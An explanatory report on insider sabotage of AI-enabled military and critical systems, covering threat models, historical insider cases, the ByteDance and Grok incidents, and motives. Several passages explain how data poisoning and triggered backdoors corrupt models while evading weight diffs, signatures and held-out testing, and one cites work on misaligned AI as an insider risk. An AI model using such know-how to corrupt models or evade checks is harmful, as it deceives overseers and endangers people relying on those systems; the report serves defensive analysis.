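# Insider sabotage of AI-enabled military and critical systems: how the threat is modeled and how it compares with the threat from states

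## What is insider sabotage of an AI-enabled system?

Insider sabotage is the deliberate use of authorized access to damage, degrade or corrupt a system. The practice is much older than computers. A machinist who deliberately spoils a batch of artillery shells is an insider saboteur. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, a command or control system, or a piece of infrastructure in which a machine-learning model produces outputs that people or machines act on. The model learns its behavior from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An insider can therefore sabotage the system in new ways, by tampering with the examples, their labels, or the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

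There is little direct evidence of this kind of sabotage in military systems. Most writing about it relies on older insider cases, laboratory experiments on models, and expert judgment.

### Who counts as an insider

Government agencies mostly define an insider by access. *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, applies the word to anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organization's resources, and its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, given in the guidance page *Insider Threat Mitigation*, covers only people who currently have authorized access. A dismissed administrator whose password still works is therefore an insider under the first definition but not the second.

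Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an "insider" as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. In May 2023 it widened the term to include everyone who has or previously had authorized access or knowledge, and defined an "insider threat" as an insider, or group of insiders, who intends to cause harm or is likely to. NPSA reasoned that the old definition did not distinguish the workforce as a whole from the few people who turn against it.

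Some scholars keep the narrower sense. For Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, what makes someone an insider is a betrayal of trust: the person exploits legitimate access, or intends to, in a way that could do harm. This is closer to ordinary speech, but it is awkward for a defender, since nobody becomes an insider until they have gone wrong or decided to. A security manager who wants to know how many people could corrupt a model needs to count them before that. So an insider, here, is a person who has, or recently had, authorized access to an organization's systems, data, sites or people, whatever that person's intentions. (Martin and Mercer also extend the word to AI systems themselves, which is a separate problem.)

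An insider need not have physical access to the equipment. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guide for nuclear sites, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. The guide illustrates authority with a headquarters manager who rarely enters the facility but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. It also counts vendors, contractors, first responders and regulators' inspectors as potential insiders, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) adds temporary employees and trusted business partners. People outside the permanent staff matter a great deal for AI-enabled systems because suppliers do so much of the work.

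### Sabotage and its neighbors

An engineer who works on a model that picks out vehicles in drone video commits sabotage if she spoils the labels so that the model will fail. If she mislabels a thousand trucks because she is tired, that is an error, not sabotage. If she invents test scores to earn a bonus, it is fraud, even though the army ends up with a worse model. Copying the weights for a foreign intelligence service is espionage, and handing them to a newspaper is a leak.

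A tired engineer's mistake and an act of sabotage may leave identical files. An investigator who has only the file cannot tell which occurred, so any count of sabotage cases is uncertain. Official definitions do not always separate the two. The US national-security definition reproduced in NIST's glossary entry for *insider threat* covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The IAEA distinguishes two kinds of insider, and only the insider adversary, who acts with awareness and intent, can be a saboteur. The other kind, the unwitting insider, is exploited by an adversary without being aware of it, as when an employee clicks on a malicious link.

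Existing definitions of sabotage also fit learned systems loosely. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US industry association, describes sabotage as an insider's destruction of electronic or physical property. CISA defines "virtual sabotage" as malicious technical action to disrupt or stop an organization's normal operations. A corrupted model may destroy nothing and keep running while its answers get worse, perhaps only in certain conditions.

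A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, came closer in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). It defines "AI corruption" as manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that makes it produce missing, inaccurate or misleading results, denies or degrades its use, or forces it to expose hidden information. But the committee also includes unintentional causes, such as heavy rain and fog on a sensor. Insider sabotage covers only the corruption that people with access cause on purpose to impair the system, and excludes extracting secrets.

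"Sabotage" here covers both attacks that make a model less capable and attacks that make it serve the attacker. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with the most advanced general-purpose models, calls only the first kind "model sabotage" and calls the second "model subversion." This section uses one term for both because an insider who uses legitimate access to plant hidden behavior in a targeting model has corrupted it, just as one who degrades its performance has.

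### One system from data to update

The National Academies committee mentions an object-detection model that is part of a larger system for fixing and targeting on a weapons platform. Suppose an air force orders such a model. Programs differ in who has access to what, so the roles described here are typical ones, based more on ordinary engineering practice than on any program's records.

The work begins with data. The air force supplies its own drone and satellite imagery, and the developer may add public datasets. Data engineers store and sort the pictures, and labelers, often a contractor's staff, draw a box around each vehicle and name it. Martin and Mercer write that many tech companies have their models fine-tuned by poorly paid gig workers "whose ethical values are largely unknown". Labelers on a classified program would normally need a clearance, so this concern applies mainly to the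 commercial models that armed forces buy. Outsiders can also tamper with public data, and the committee warns that such manipulation can be difficult to detect even when the developer adds its own mission data.

Next, engineers, usually at a private company, train the model by running software that adjusts its weights until it labels the images correctly. Many start from a model that another firm has already trained on general material, which makes that firm's staff indirect insiders. Banerjee and Aarne identify two groups of insiders at AI developers. Junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions are less visible than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. The computing center's administrators are also insiders.

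A test team then runs the model on images that the developer held back from training. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, a Pentagon directive of January 2023 also requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to assess whether testing has met the required standard. Testers do not normally change the model, but they hold the test images and the pass mark, so their position is much like that of the IAEA's inspectors.

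Systems engineers at a prime contractor connect the approved model to cameras, maps, displays and perhaps fire control, using a lot of open-source software. They decide how confident the model must be before it flags a vehicle, and what the rest of the system does with the flag. Once the system is in service, operators, unit maintainers, network administrators and the vendor's field technicians have access to it. Few of them can access the model's weights, but they can reach the settings, the sensors and the screens that show the output.

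The model's accuracy slips over time as landscapes change, sensors get dirty, and software updates slightly alter the images. The developer therefore retrains the model on new imagery and ships another version, which gives everyone from the first two stages another chance to affect it. The committee notes that an adversary can manipulate training data during retraining as well as at the start. Because the model changes, a test it passed in its first year is weak evidence about the version in use two years later.

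AI-enabled systems are still exposed to older threats. The committee lists software flaws, supply chains, networks and insiders among these traditional threats, and judges that they "frequently dominate" the new ones that AI brings. That was expert opinion in 2023 and isn't based on a count of incidents, but the logic is sound, because a saboteur who can already disable the network may have no reason to attack the model.

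### Why corrupted behavior is hard to inspect

Security engineers protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets, including a model's weights and training data, stay secret. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, code or weights without authorization. But a labeler has permission to edit labels, and a malicious edit looks like routine work in the access log. For integrity to cover sabotage by insiders, authorization has to mean authority to make that change for the organization's purposes, not just permission to edit.

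Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets less attention than confidentiality or availability. Outages cost money, so companies protect availability without prompting, and RAND, a US research institute, has produced a well-known framework for protecting the confidentiality of model weights. They find no equivalent for integrity. CISA's guide to insider threats, revised in September 2026, is a small piece of further evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use by insiders to manipulate or deceive people. It does not address insiders who target AI systems.

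Sabotage is harder to find in a neural network than in ordinary software. If a programmer slips a malicious line into a program, a colleague can compare the new version with the old one and read the added line, though reviewers sometimes miss things. A neural network's behavior is spread across millions or billions of weights that mean little individually. Every legitimate round of training changes vast numbers of them, so comparing the weights before and after shows mainly that training took place.

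Data poisoning, the corruption of a model through the data it learns from, exploits this. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples can bias a model's outputs and leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". A digital signature on the finished weights proves only that nobody has swapped the file since it was signed, so a model that learned from bad data will still have a valid signature. Tampering through training is harder to detect than crude changes to the weights themselves, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise, which stand out against the snapshots and performance records that developers routinely keep.

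The remaining option is to test the model's behavior. Testing it on images held back from training will show whether it has become worse overall. The same test will miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under a particular condition (the trigger), if that condition never comes up. The National Academies committee considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

### How far armed forces and infrastructure rely on AI

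The US armed forces now use AI on a large scale. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures from official statements and press reports. GenAI.mil, the internal generative-AI platform of the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), has passed 1.3 million users, and the Marine Corps has made it its enterprise AI platform. Personnel can use it to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and these agents are authorized to work on the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Models also run on classified networks. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat AI models as potential insiders, so they have reason to stress how widely the military uses them, but the user count comes from the department itself.

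What sabotage could do depends more on how a system's output is used than on how many people use it. In an advisory use, a person reads the output and decides what to do, as when an analyst gets a summary or a planner gets a draft. The Congressional Research Service, as Pistillo and colleagues report, finds that AI is used in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the first two are largely advisory. In a control use, the output operates equipment without a new human decision each time, as when a model steers a drone or trips a breaker on a power line. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons shows that the Pentagon plans for control uses, but it does not indicate how many are in service.

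Targeting falls between the two. Press and think-tank accounts cited by Pistillo and colleagues describe AI-embedded systems that identify and rank targets in real time during live operations. A human may still approve each strike, but if that person has only seconds to decide and no other source to check, the model's advice is close to being the decision. AI-written code also makes the two harder to separate, because an advisory tool that helps a programmer today may shape the software that controls a machine next year.

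These figures do not apply to power, water or transport. The IAEA observes that modern nuclear facilities rely on computer-based controls and networks, but this covers computers in general and does not measure the use of machine learning. The distinction between advisory systems and those in control still applies in these sectors. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand for a dispatcher is advisory, while one that adjusts generators by itself is in control.

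### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured statement of who might attack, why, with what access and skill, by what path, and with what consequence. The air force's vehicle detector can serve as an invented example.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who attacks, and with whose help | A contractor's labeler, acting alone |
| Motive | Why | Revenge for a dismissal notice |
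| Access | What the actor can reach | Labels for one class of vehicle |
| Skill | What the actor knows how to do | Expert with the labeling tool, no training in machine learning |
| Path | How the access leads to an effect, and which checks lie between | Wrong labels get through a spot check and into the next retraining |
| Consequence | What follows if nobody intervenes | The detector misses that vehicle more often |

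A change in one attribute, such as motive, can make an insider a very different threat. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, alone or in combination. A data labeler being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service is a different adversary from an angry one, because he has the service's skill and patience behind him. A lone insider acts without direction or support from a state or other organization. A state-directed insider is one whom a government has recruited, coerced or placed. Banerjee and Aarne list states and insiders separately in their table of attackers, but they also include insider recruitment among the ways a state gets in, and they acknowledge the overlap. Anyone who compares the two threats has to decide first whether to count a recruited employee under insiders or under states. At nuclear sites, the authorities can turn descriptions of potential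 adversaries into a design basis threat, an official account of the adversary that the site's protection must be able to defeat.

How much the rest of the table matters depends on the consequence column. Here, an outcome is catastrophic if it causes mass casualties, the loss of a vital national function or a serious risk of major war. A crashed drone or a blackout of a few hours falls well short of this. A single misdirected strike on a house would be horrible, but it would also fall short unless it threatened to start a major war. There is no agreed threshold for deaths, so borderline cases will remain matters of judgment. The IAEA reasons from consequences in a similar way. It has operators identify which material on a site could lead to unacceptable radiological consequences, then work out which combinations of an insider's actions might cause them. The same labels, spoiled by the same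 aggrieved contractor, could end up in a model that sorts maintenance photographs or in one that helps to warn of a missile attack, and only the second case comes close to being catastrophic.

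## Who has sabotaged systems from the inside, and why?

Insiders have sabotaged reactors, sewage pumps, company networks and at least one airliner. As far as anyone outside the AI companies can tell, they have rarely sabotaged AI. The older cases are still useful for a threat model because they provide real examples of actors and motives. They are less useful for modeling consequences, since most of these people did limited damage and many seem to have wanted no more than that.

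### Nuclear sites

In December 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, a champion fencer working as a contractor at the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa, set off explosives on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel. The plant had not started operating, and no radioactivity escaped. Camp and Williams compare nuclear insiders with spies in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. They report that Wilkinson had stolen the plant's blueprints during an earlier contract and taken them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting apartheid. The ANC encouraged him to carry out the attack himself and trained him, and he returned to the plant on a second temporary contract. By most accounts he delayed the plant by about 18 months. He escaped, and a journalist who interviewed him published the story in 1995.

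Wilkinson had an organization behind him, but it was not a state, so he was neither a lone insider nor a state-directed one. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, group Koeberg with incidents that insiders apparently meant as a message to management. That seems a poor description of Koeberg, which was attacked by a movement at war with the government.

In 2012, staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found engine coolant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator. The plant was shut down, but the generator would have failed if the site had lost outside power and needed it. The operator reported "evidence of potential tampering" to the regulator. Bunn and Sagan treat the case as apparent insider sabotage and name no culprit. It did far less damage than the sabotage at Koeberg, but it is closer to what defenders of AI systems have to worry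 about. The fault would have had no effect until the generator was needed in an emergency, so only an inspection could reveal it beforehand. A backdoor in a model also has no effect until its trigger condition occurs.

In August 2014, somebody opened a valve at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor and drained the turbine's lubricating oil. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed offline until December. The damage was on the non-nuclear side of the plant. Investigators never identified the person, so the motive is unknown. Camp and Williams mention a possible link to Islamic extremists, because footage of another Belgian nuclear facility was found in the apartment of a suspect in the Paris attacks. That is weak evidence about who sabotaged Doel.

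Besides these famous incidents, there were many smaller ones. Bunn and Sagan cite a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that listed 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites from 1974 to 1980, most of them probably the work of insiders. That is between four and five a year in one country. The list does not give a rate of dangerous sabotage, because some of the acts may have been accidents and some took place at sites still under construction. It does suggest that insiders tamper with nuclear plants more often than once in a generation.

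### Other critical systems

Early in 2000, Vitek Boden sent radio commands that stopped sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. He had worked for the supplier that installed the control system, but had left the firm and asked the council for a job, and the council had turned him down. Staff first suspected faults in the new equipment, until an engineer monitoring the radio signals concluded that a person was sending the commands. Boden interfered with the system at least 46 times, and about 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Police stopped his car in April and found a laptop and radio equipment, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison. Boden never worked for the organization he attacked, as Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss point out in a 2008 case study, so a security manager who considered only the council's employees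 would have missed him.

Davis Lu had been employed as a software developer at Eaton, which makes power-management equipment, for about a decade when a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. According to the US Justice Department, he planted code that crashed servers and other code that would lock out users if the company disabled his account. Eaton disabled the account when it dismissed him in September 2019, and thousands of users around the world lost access. Investigators traced the code to his account and found relevant searches in his internet history. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. Prosecutors estimated the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while his lawyers put them far lower.

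Lu's code had a trigger, as a backdoor in a model does, but unlike such a backdoor, it was readable once Eaton's engineers found it.

The 2001 anthrax letters were far more harmful, although they fit the definition of sabotage only loosely. At least five letters containing anthrax spores went to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died, and the spores contaminated 35 postal facilities. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, who had legitimate access to anthrax. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, he was an insider who used the access his job gave him to attack people outside the laboratory, while the laboratory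 itself kept working.

Bunn and Sagan think he probably wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, which would have raised the value of his own vaccine research and impressed a colleague. They argue that he did not intend mass killing, since a man with his expertise could have killed many more people. That is plausible, but they are inferring the motive of a man who died without being convicted.

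An airline pilot caused the largest loss of life in this group. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. French investigators found that he had a history of depression and had hidden from the airline that a doctor had recently declared him unfit to work. Nobody had recruited him, and he needed only the skills of his job. The case shows that a lone insider can kill on a large scale, though his method worked only because he controlled a vehicle whose crash could kill everyone aboard.

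### Sabotage of AI systems

The closest known case of AI sabotage was at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on hidden backdoors, describes the allegation as code manipulation and unauthorized modifications. Chinese press reports said the motive was a dispute over computing resources. ByteDance denied rumors that the intern had disrupted thousands of processors and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

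Most of what is public comes from the company and from unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. The allegation is still plausible, because an intern would have had the hands-on access to training that Banerjee and Aarne ascribe to junior staff. The intern is accused of wasting other people's work, a crude kind of sabotage that colleagues notice because their training runs keep failing. Nobody has accused him of planting hidden behavior in a model.

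Employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered its chatbot Grok by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, rather than its weights. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had bypassed its code review to make an unauthorized change. Users noticed both changes quickly because the output was so odd.

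If xAI's account is right, the February change was not sabotage, since the employee did not mean to impair the product. The May change might have been, but xAI has not publicly named the person or given a motive. Blaming a rogue employee is also convenient for an embarrassed company, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Both episodes show that someone with no skill in machine learning can alter the behavior of a model that millions of people use by changing a few lines of text.

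No public case involves a backdoor trained into an AI model. Reese and colleagues write that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", but they warn that this does not guarantee safety. Their examples of insiders at technology companies are mostly people accused of taking secrets from firms such as Tesla, Google and Yahoo.

### Spying and theft

Courts have dealt with far more theft of AI secrets than sabotage of AI. The best-known defendant is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while pursuing business ventures in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts each of trade-secret theft and economic espionage (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for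 AI-related economic espionage.

In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, which is above the standard range of zero to six months given in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

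This case shows how hard it can be to sort insiders into "lone" and "state-directed". Prosecutors had a named suspect, his files and his business plans, yet after an 11-day trial the judge found insufficient evidence that he intended to benefit a government. There is much less evidence about an unknown saboteur such as the one at Doel.

On September 30, 2026, a team sweeping an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found a recording device plugged into the back of a television, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The FBI arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications. They allege that he used AI chatbots to help build and hide the device, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged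 an OpenAI conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have hinted at more than the charge covers. In a November 23 filing, they wrote that the engineer had stored dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many touching on possible trade secrets, and had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports both claims and his lawyer's reply that he has no special or covert ties to that government. Yet a week earlier, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. On November 24, a judge granted bail and remarked that there was "no spy story" before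 the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on January 20, though the defense wants a delay.

Neither case is sabotage. A thief usually wants the system to keep working and needs only to read or copy material, while a saboteur must be able to change something. But the two kinds of access can overlap. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices raised a concern about secrecy, telling Reuters in a report carried by The Indian Express that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Three people familiar with those practices also raised a concern about integrity, saying that employees often modified internal research tools and that the company did not always test these changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive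 work and its model weights elsewhere, under strict controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

### What drives people to sabotage

Resentment at work is the most common explanation for sabotage, and there is decent evidence for it, much of it from CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2008 Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak of CERT analyzed cases in which insiders had sabotaged information technology in US critical infrastructure. Bunn and Sagan quote their figures. In 92% of the cases, the attack followed a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion, a transfer or a dispute with an employer. Colleagues already saw well over half of the insiders as disgruntled, and supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior by 97% of the insiders before they attacked.

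The CERT researchers arranged these findings in a sequence. A person expects something from the job, perhaps freedom or status, and loses it. He becomes resentful and behaves badly, and his managers either ignore this or punish him, which can deepen the resentment. He then prepares an attack, often by creating access that the organization doesn't know about, and carries it out, sometimes after he has left. Lu's case follows this sequence closely, and so does Boden's, except that the council that turned him down was not his employer.

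The critical-path model extends a similar idea to spies, leakers and violent insiders. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers described it in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In their account, a person starts with certain predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules, and then comes under personal, professional or financial stress. The person begins to behave in ways that worry other people, and the organization responds badly, by doing nothing or by making matters worse. Shaw and Sellers hold that the risk of a hostile act grows as these factors accumulate. On this view, insiders usually become threats during their employment, and the employer has several chances to intervene.

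Money drives theft more than sabotage. In Camp and Williams' comparison, money motivated seven of the ten spies and five of the seven nuclear insiders. But most of the nuclear cases were thefts, and only two, Koeberg and Doel, were sabotage. Wilkinson, the Koeberg saboteur, acted from conviction, and the Doel saboteur's motive is unknown. A thief can hope to sell stolen uranium, but a saboteur makes no money from wrecking a turbine unless someone pays for it.

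Ideology can motivate an insider who has no personal grievance. Wilkinson objected to the South African state, and nothing in the usual accounts suggests that he was angry with his supervisors. A model based on demotions and quarrels would have been unlikely to flag him. Ideological insiders in Bunn and Sagan's collection were also more willing to kill. Two Sikh bodyguards murdered the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, after she sent troops against separatists in the Golden Temple. Pakistani military personnel working with al-Qaeda twice came close to killing President Pervez Musharraf.

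A coerced insider needs no motive beyond fear. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million from the bank's vault. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of joining in willingly, but a court acquitted him. The bank had required two managers to open the vault together, but the gang coerced both. Bunn and Sagan cite an older RAND study of major crimes which found that such tactics often succeed. These cases are robberies, so they are evidence only by analogy that coercion would work for sabotage. A coerced engineer might have to act normally for weeks while a model trained, which seems harder than opening a vault on one night.

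Insiders often make the first approach. Most of the ten spies whom Camp and Williams studied decided to volunteer before any intelligence service directed them, and some, including the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, decided after a crisis such as divorce. Wilkinson, too, approached the ANC first. Governments also recruit saboteurs, as they reportedly did to get the Stuxnet worm into an Iranian nuclear plant. But a defender who watches only for foreign recruiters would miss employees who are already seeking a buyer or a cause.

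### How well the warning signs predict sabotage

The CERT figures are much less useful for catching saboteurs early than they seem. They describe what fraction of known saboteurs had behaved worryingly, whereas a manager needs to know what fraction of worrying employees will become saboteurs. Suppose an organization has 10,000 employees, one of whom will commit sabotage this year. Suppose also that 97% of saboteurs show warning signs, and that 5% of everyone else does too, because people get divorced, drink, and quarrel with their managers. About 500 innocent employees will then show the signs, so any one employee who shows them has roughly a one in 500 chance of being the saboteur. The 5% and the single saboteur are invented, but sabotage is so rare that the signs would predict it poorly with any realistic numbers.

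Camp and Williams trace three of their seven nuclear cases to the economic hardship that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. But millions of people went through the same hardship, including many nuclear workers who stole nothing.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that Lu planted malicious code will read his earlier complaints as a warning, but would ignore the same complaints from a colleague who retired without incident. A fair test would compare saboteurs with similar employees who had similar setbacks and did no harm. The CERT work and the critical-path model both started from known offenders, so they cannot provide that comparison on their own. Organizations may also be more likely to catch offenders who had already drawn attention to themselves, which would inflate the 97% figure.

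The historical cases give mixed support to the grievance pattern. Boden and Lu fit it well, and the ByteDance intern fits if the press accounts are accurate. Lubitz was under severe personal stress and concealed it, which fits the critical path better than it fits workplace revenge. Wilkinson does not fit the grievance pattern. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible for San Onofre, Doel or the second Grok change, so those cases neither support nor undermine it.

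The research is still useful because it suggests when an organization should take care, especially during a dismissal or demotion. An employer can also help a troubled employee without predicting sabotage. But a risk score computed from these factors would mostly pick out unhappy people who are no danger to anyone.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan studied the organizations where insiders work. Their guide draws ten lessons about what not to do from serious failures at intelligence agencies, armies, banks and nuclear sites. Most are about false assumptions that managers make.

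Organizations can be wrong to assume that their own staff are loyal. Indira Gandhi's officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter after the temple attack, but she refused for political reasons. Her security chief later admitted that he had prepared for an attack from outside. Adding guards may not help, since guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites. Background checks also provide limited protection. Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests, and Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian institute in 1992, was a longtime trusted employee.

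People can fail to act on even blatant warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing to colleagues before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His superiors gave him positive reviews, partly because removing him would have been slow and unpleasant and he was about to transfer anyway. Two FBI-led teams each believed that the other was monitoring his emails to a foreign extremist. Sharif Mobley, a laborer who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and talked of holy war. Apparently no coworker reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He never had access to the plants' vital areas, and nobody has accused him of sabotage.

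Camp and Williams support this lesson with different cases. They found no strong habit of reporting in any of their seven nuclear cases, and in two of them colleagues knew about the crime and stayed silent. At one Russian plant, workers excused the thieves by saying there was no other way to make money.

Security planners also tend to imagine one insider at a time. When Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, most considered a threat from a single insider highly credible, but none said the same of a group. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database that Bunn and Sagan use. In 1998, a group at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. An engineer's change to an AI system may need a colleague's approval, but that check fails if the colleague is part of the plan.

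Other cases show that security can be weaker in practice than on paper. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. Guards ignored the alarms because a new detection system kept producing false ones, and the cameras they could have used to check had been broken for months. Some years earlier, guard-force managers at the same site had told their guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guard company scored "outstanding" and collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Insiders learn about weaknesses like these on the job. Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI while working there, could search its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

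Bunn and Sagan also warn against looking only for malice. Besides Ivins, they cite Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear plant so that managers would see the need for better security and reward him. Similar sabotage seems a real possibility at AI companies, where some employees think their employers are reckless and might persuade themselves that a small demonstration would do good. There is no public case of this, and screening for disloyalty would probably miss such people, who may feel more loyal than anyone else. Bunn and Sagan's last lesson is to prepare for failure as well as try to prevent it. They cite the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the operator had prepared poorly for a severe accident because it considered one practically unthinkable.

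The guide is persuasive about what can go wrong but offers little evidence of how often it does, because Bunn and Sagan chose cases that illustrate mistakes and did not study organizations that avoided them. Most of the cases concern theft, spying or assassination, and few involve sabotage. But the lessons about ignored warnings and unenforced rules describe how organizations behave, and there is no obvious reason why an AI laboratory or a defense contractor would avoid the same failures.

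### What the record leaves out

Any list of known saboteurs leaves out those whose sabotage was never noticed. Explosions and sewage floods are obvious, but somebody had to find the coolant at San Onofre. A model that an insider has made slightly worse might never arouse suspicion, since engineers expect models to make mistakes and would look first for bad data or a bug. People at Maroochy also looked for faults first, even though the pumps there were far simpler than a neural network. The absence of confirmed backdoors is therefore weaker evidence that AI systems have not been sabotaged than the absence of explosions would be for power plants.

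Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. Armed forces classify incidents in weapons and command systems, and companies have commercial reasons to dismiss a saboteur without publicity. Camp and Williams complain that few nuclear insider cases are public and that even the most thorough collection has only seven. Bunn and Sagan observe that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety accidents but have no comparable system for security incidents. It is impossible to say how many military cases exist or whether they resemble the public ones.

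There is little evidence on the question that matters most for catastrophic risk, which is how likely an insider is to attack a critical system in order to kill many people. Lubitz killed everyone on board his aircraft, and Hasan and the two bodyguards meant to kill, but none of them attacked a wider system on which a country depends. Most of the saboteurs who did attack such systems seem to have wanted revenge, attention or delay. Perhaps people who want mass death rarely obtain trusted technical jobs, or perhaps screening and supervision stopped some of them before the public heard about it. There have been too few attempts to distinguish between these explanations, or to estimate how likely the next disgruntled engineer is to resemble Lubitz rather than Lu.

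## How could an insider corrupt an AI model?

Most publicly known saboteurs used simple means, such as explosives, an open valve or a few lines of code. An insider has more options with a machine-learning model, and could tamper with its initial training data, the examples and ratings used to refine it, the training code, the stored weights, the tests it must pass, or the settings it runs with. Almost everything known about the subtler attacks comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers corrupt their own models and then try to detect the damage.

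### Degrading a model and subverting it

In their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between degrading a model and subverting it. A degraded model may be less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, whereas a subverted model serves the attacker while seeming to work normally. For example, a degraded vehicle detector misses more vehicles of every kind, while a subverted one might miss only those with a certain marking.

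Developers measure performance constantly, so Banerjee and Aarne expect them to notice degradation fairly easily. This seems right for large losses. Developers could mistake a small loss for normal variation between training runs, but a small loss would usually do less harm.

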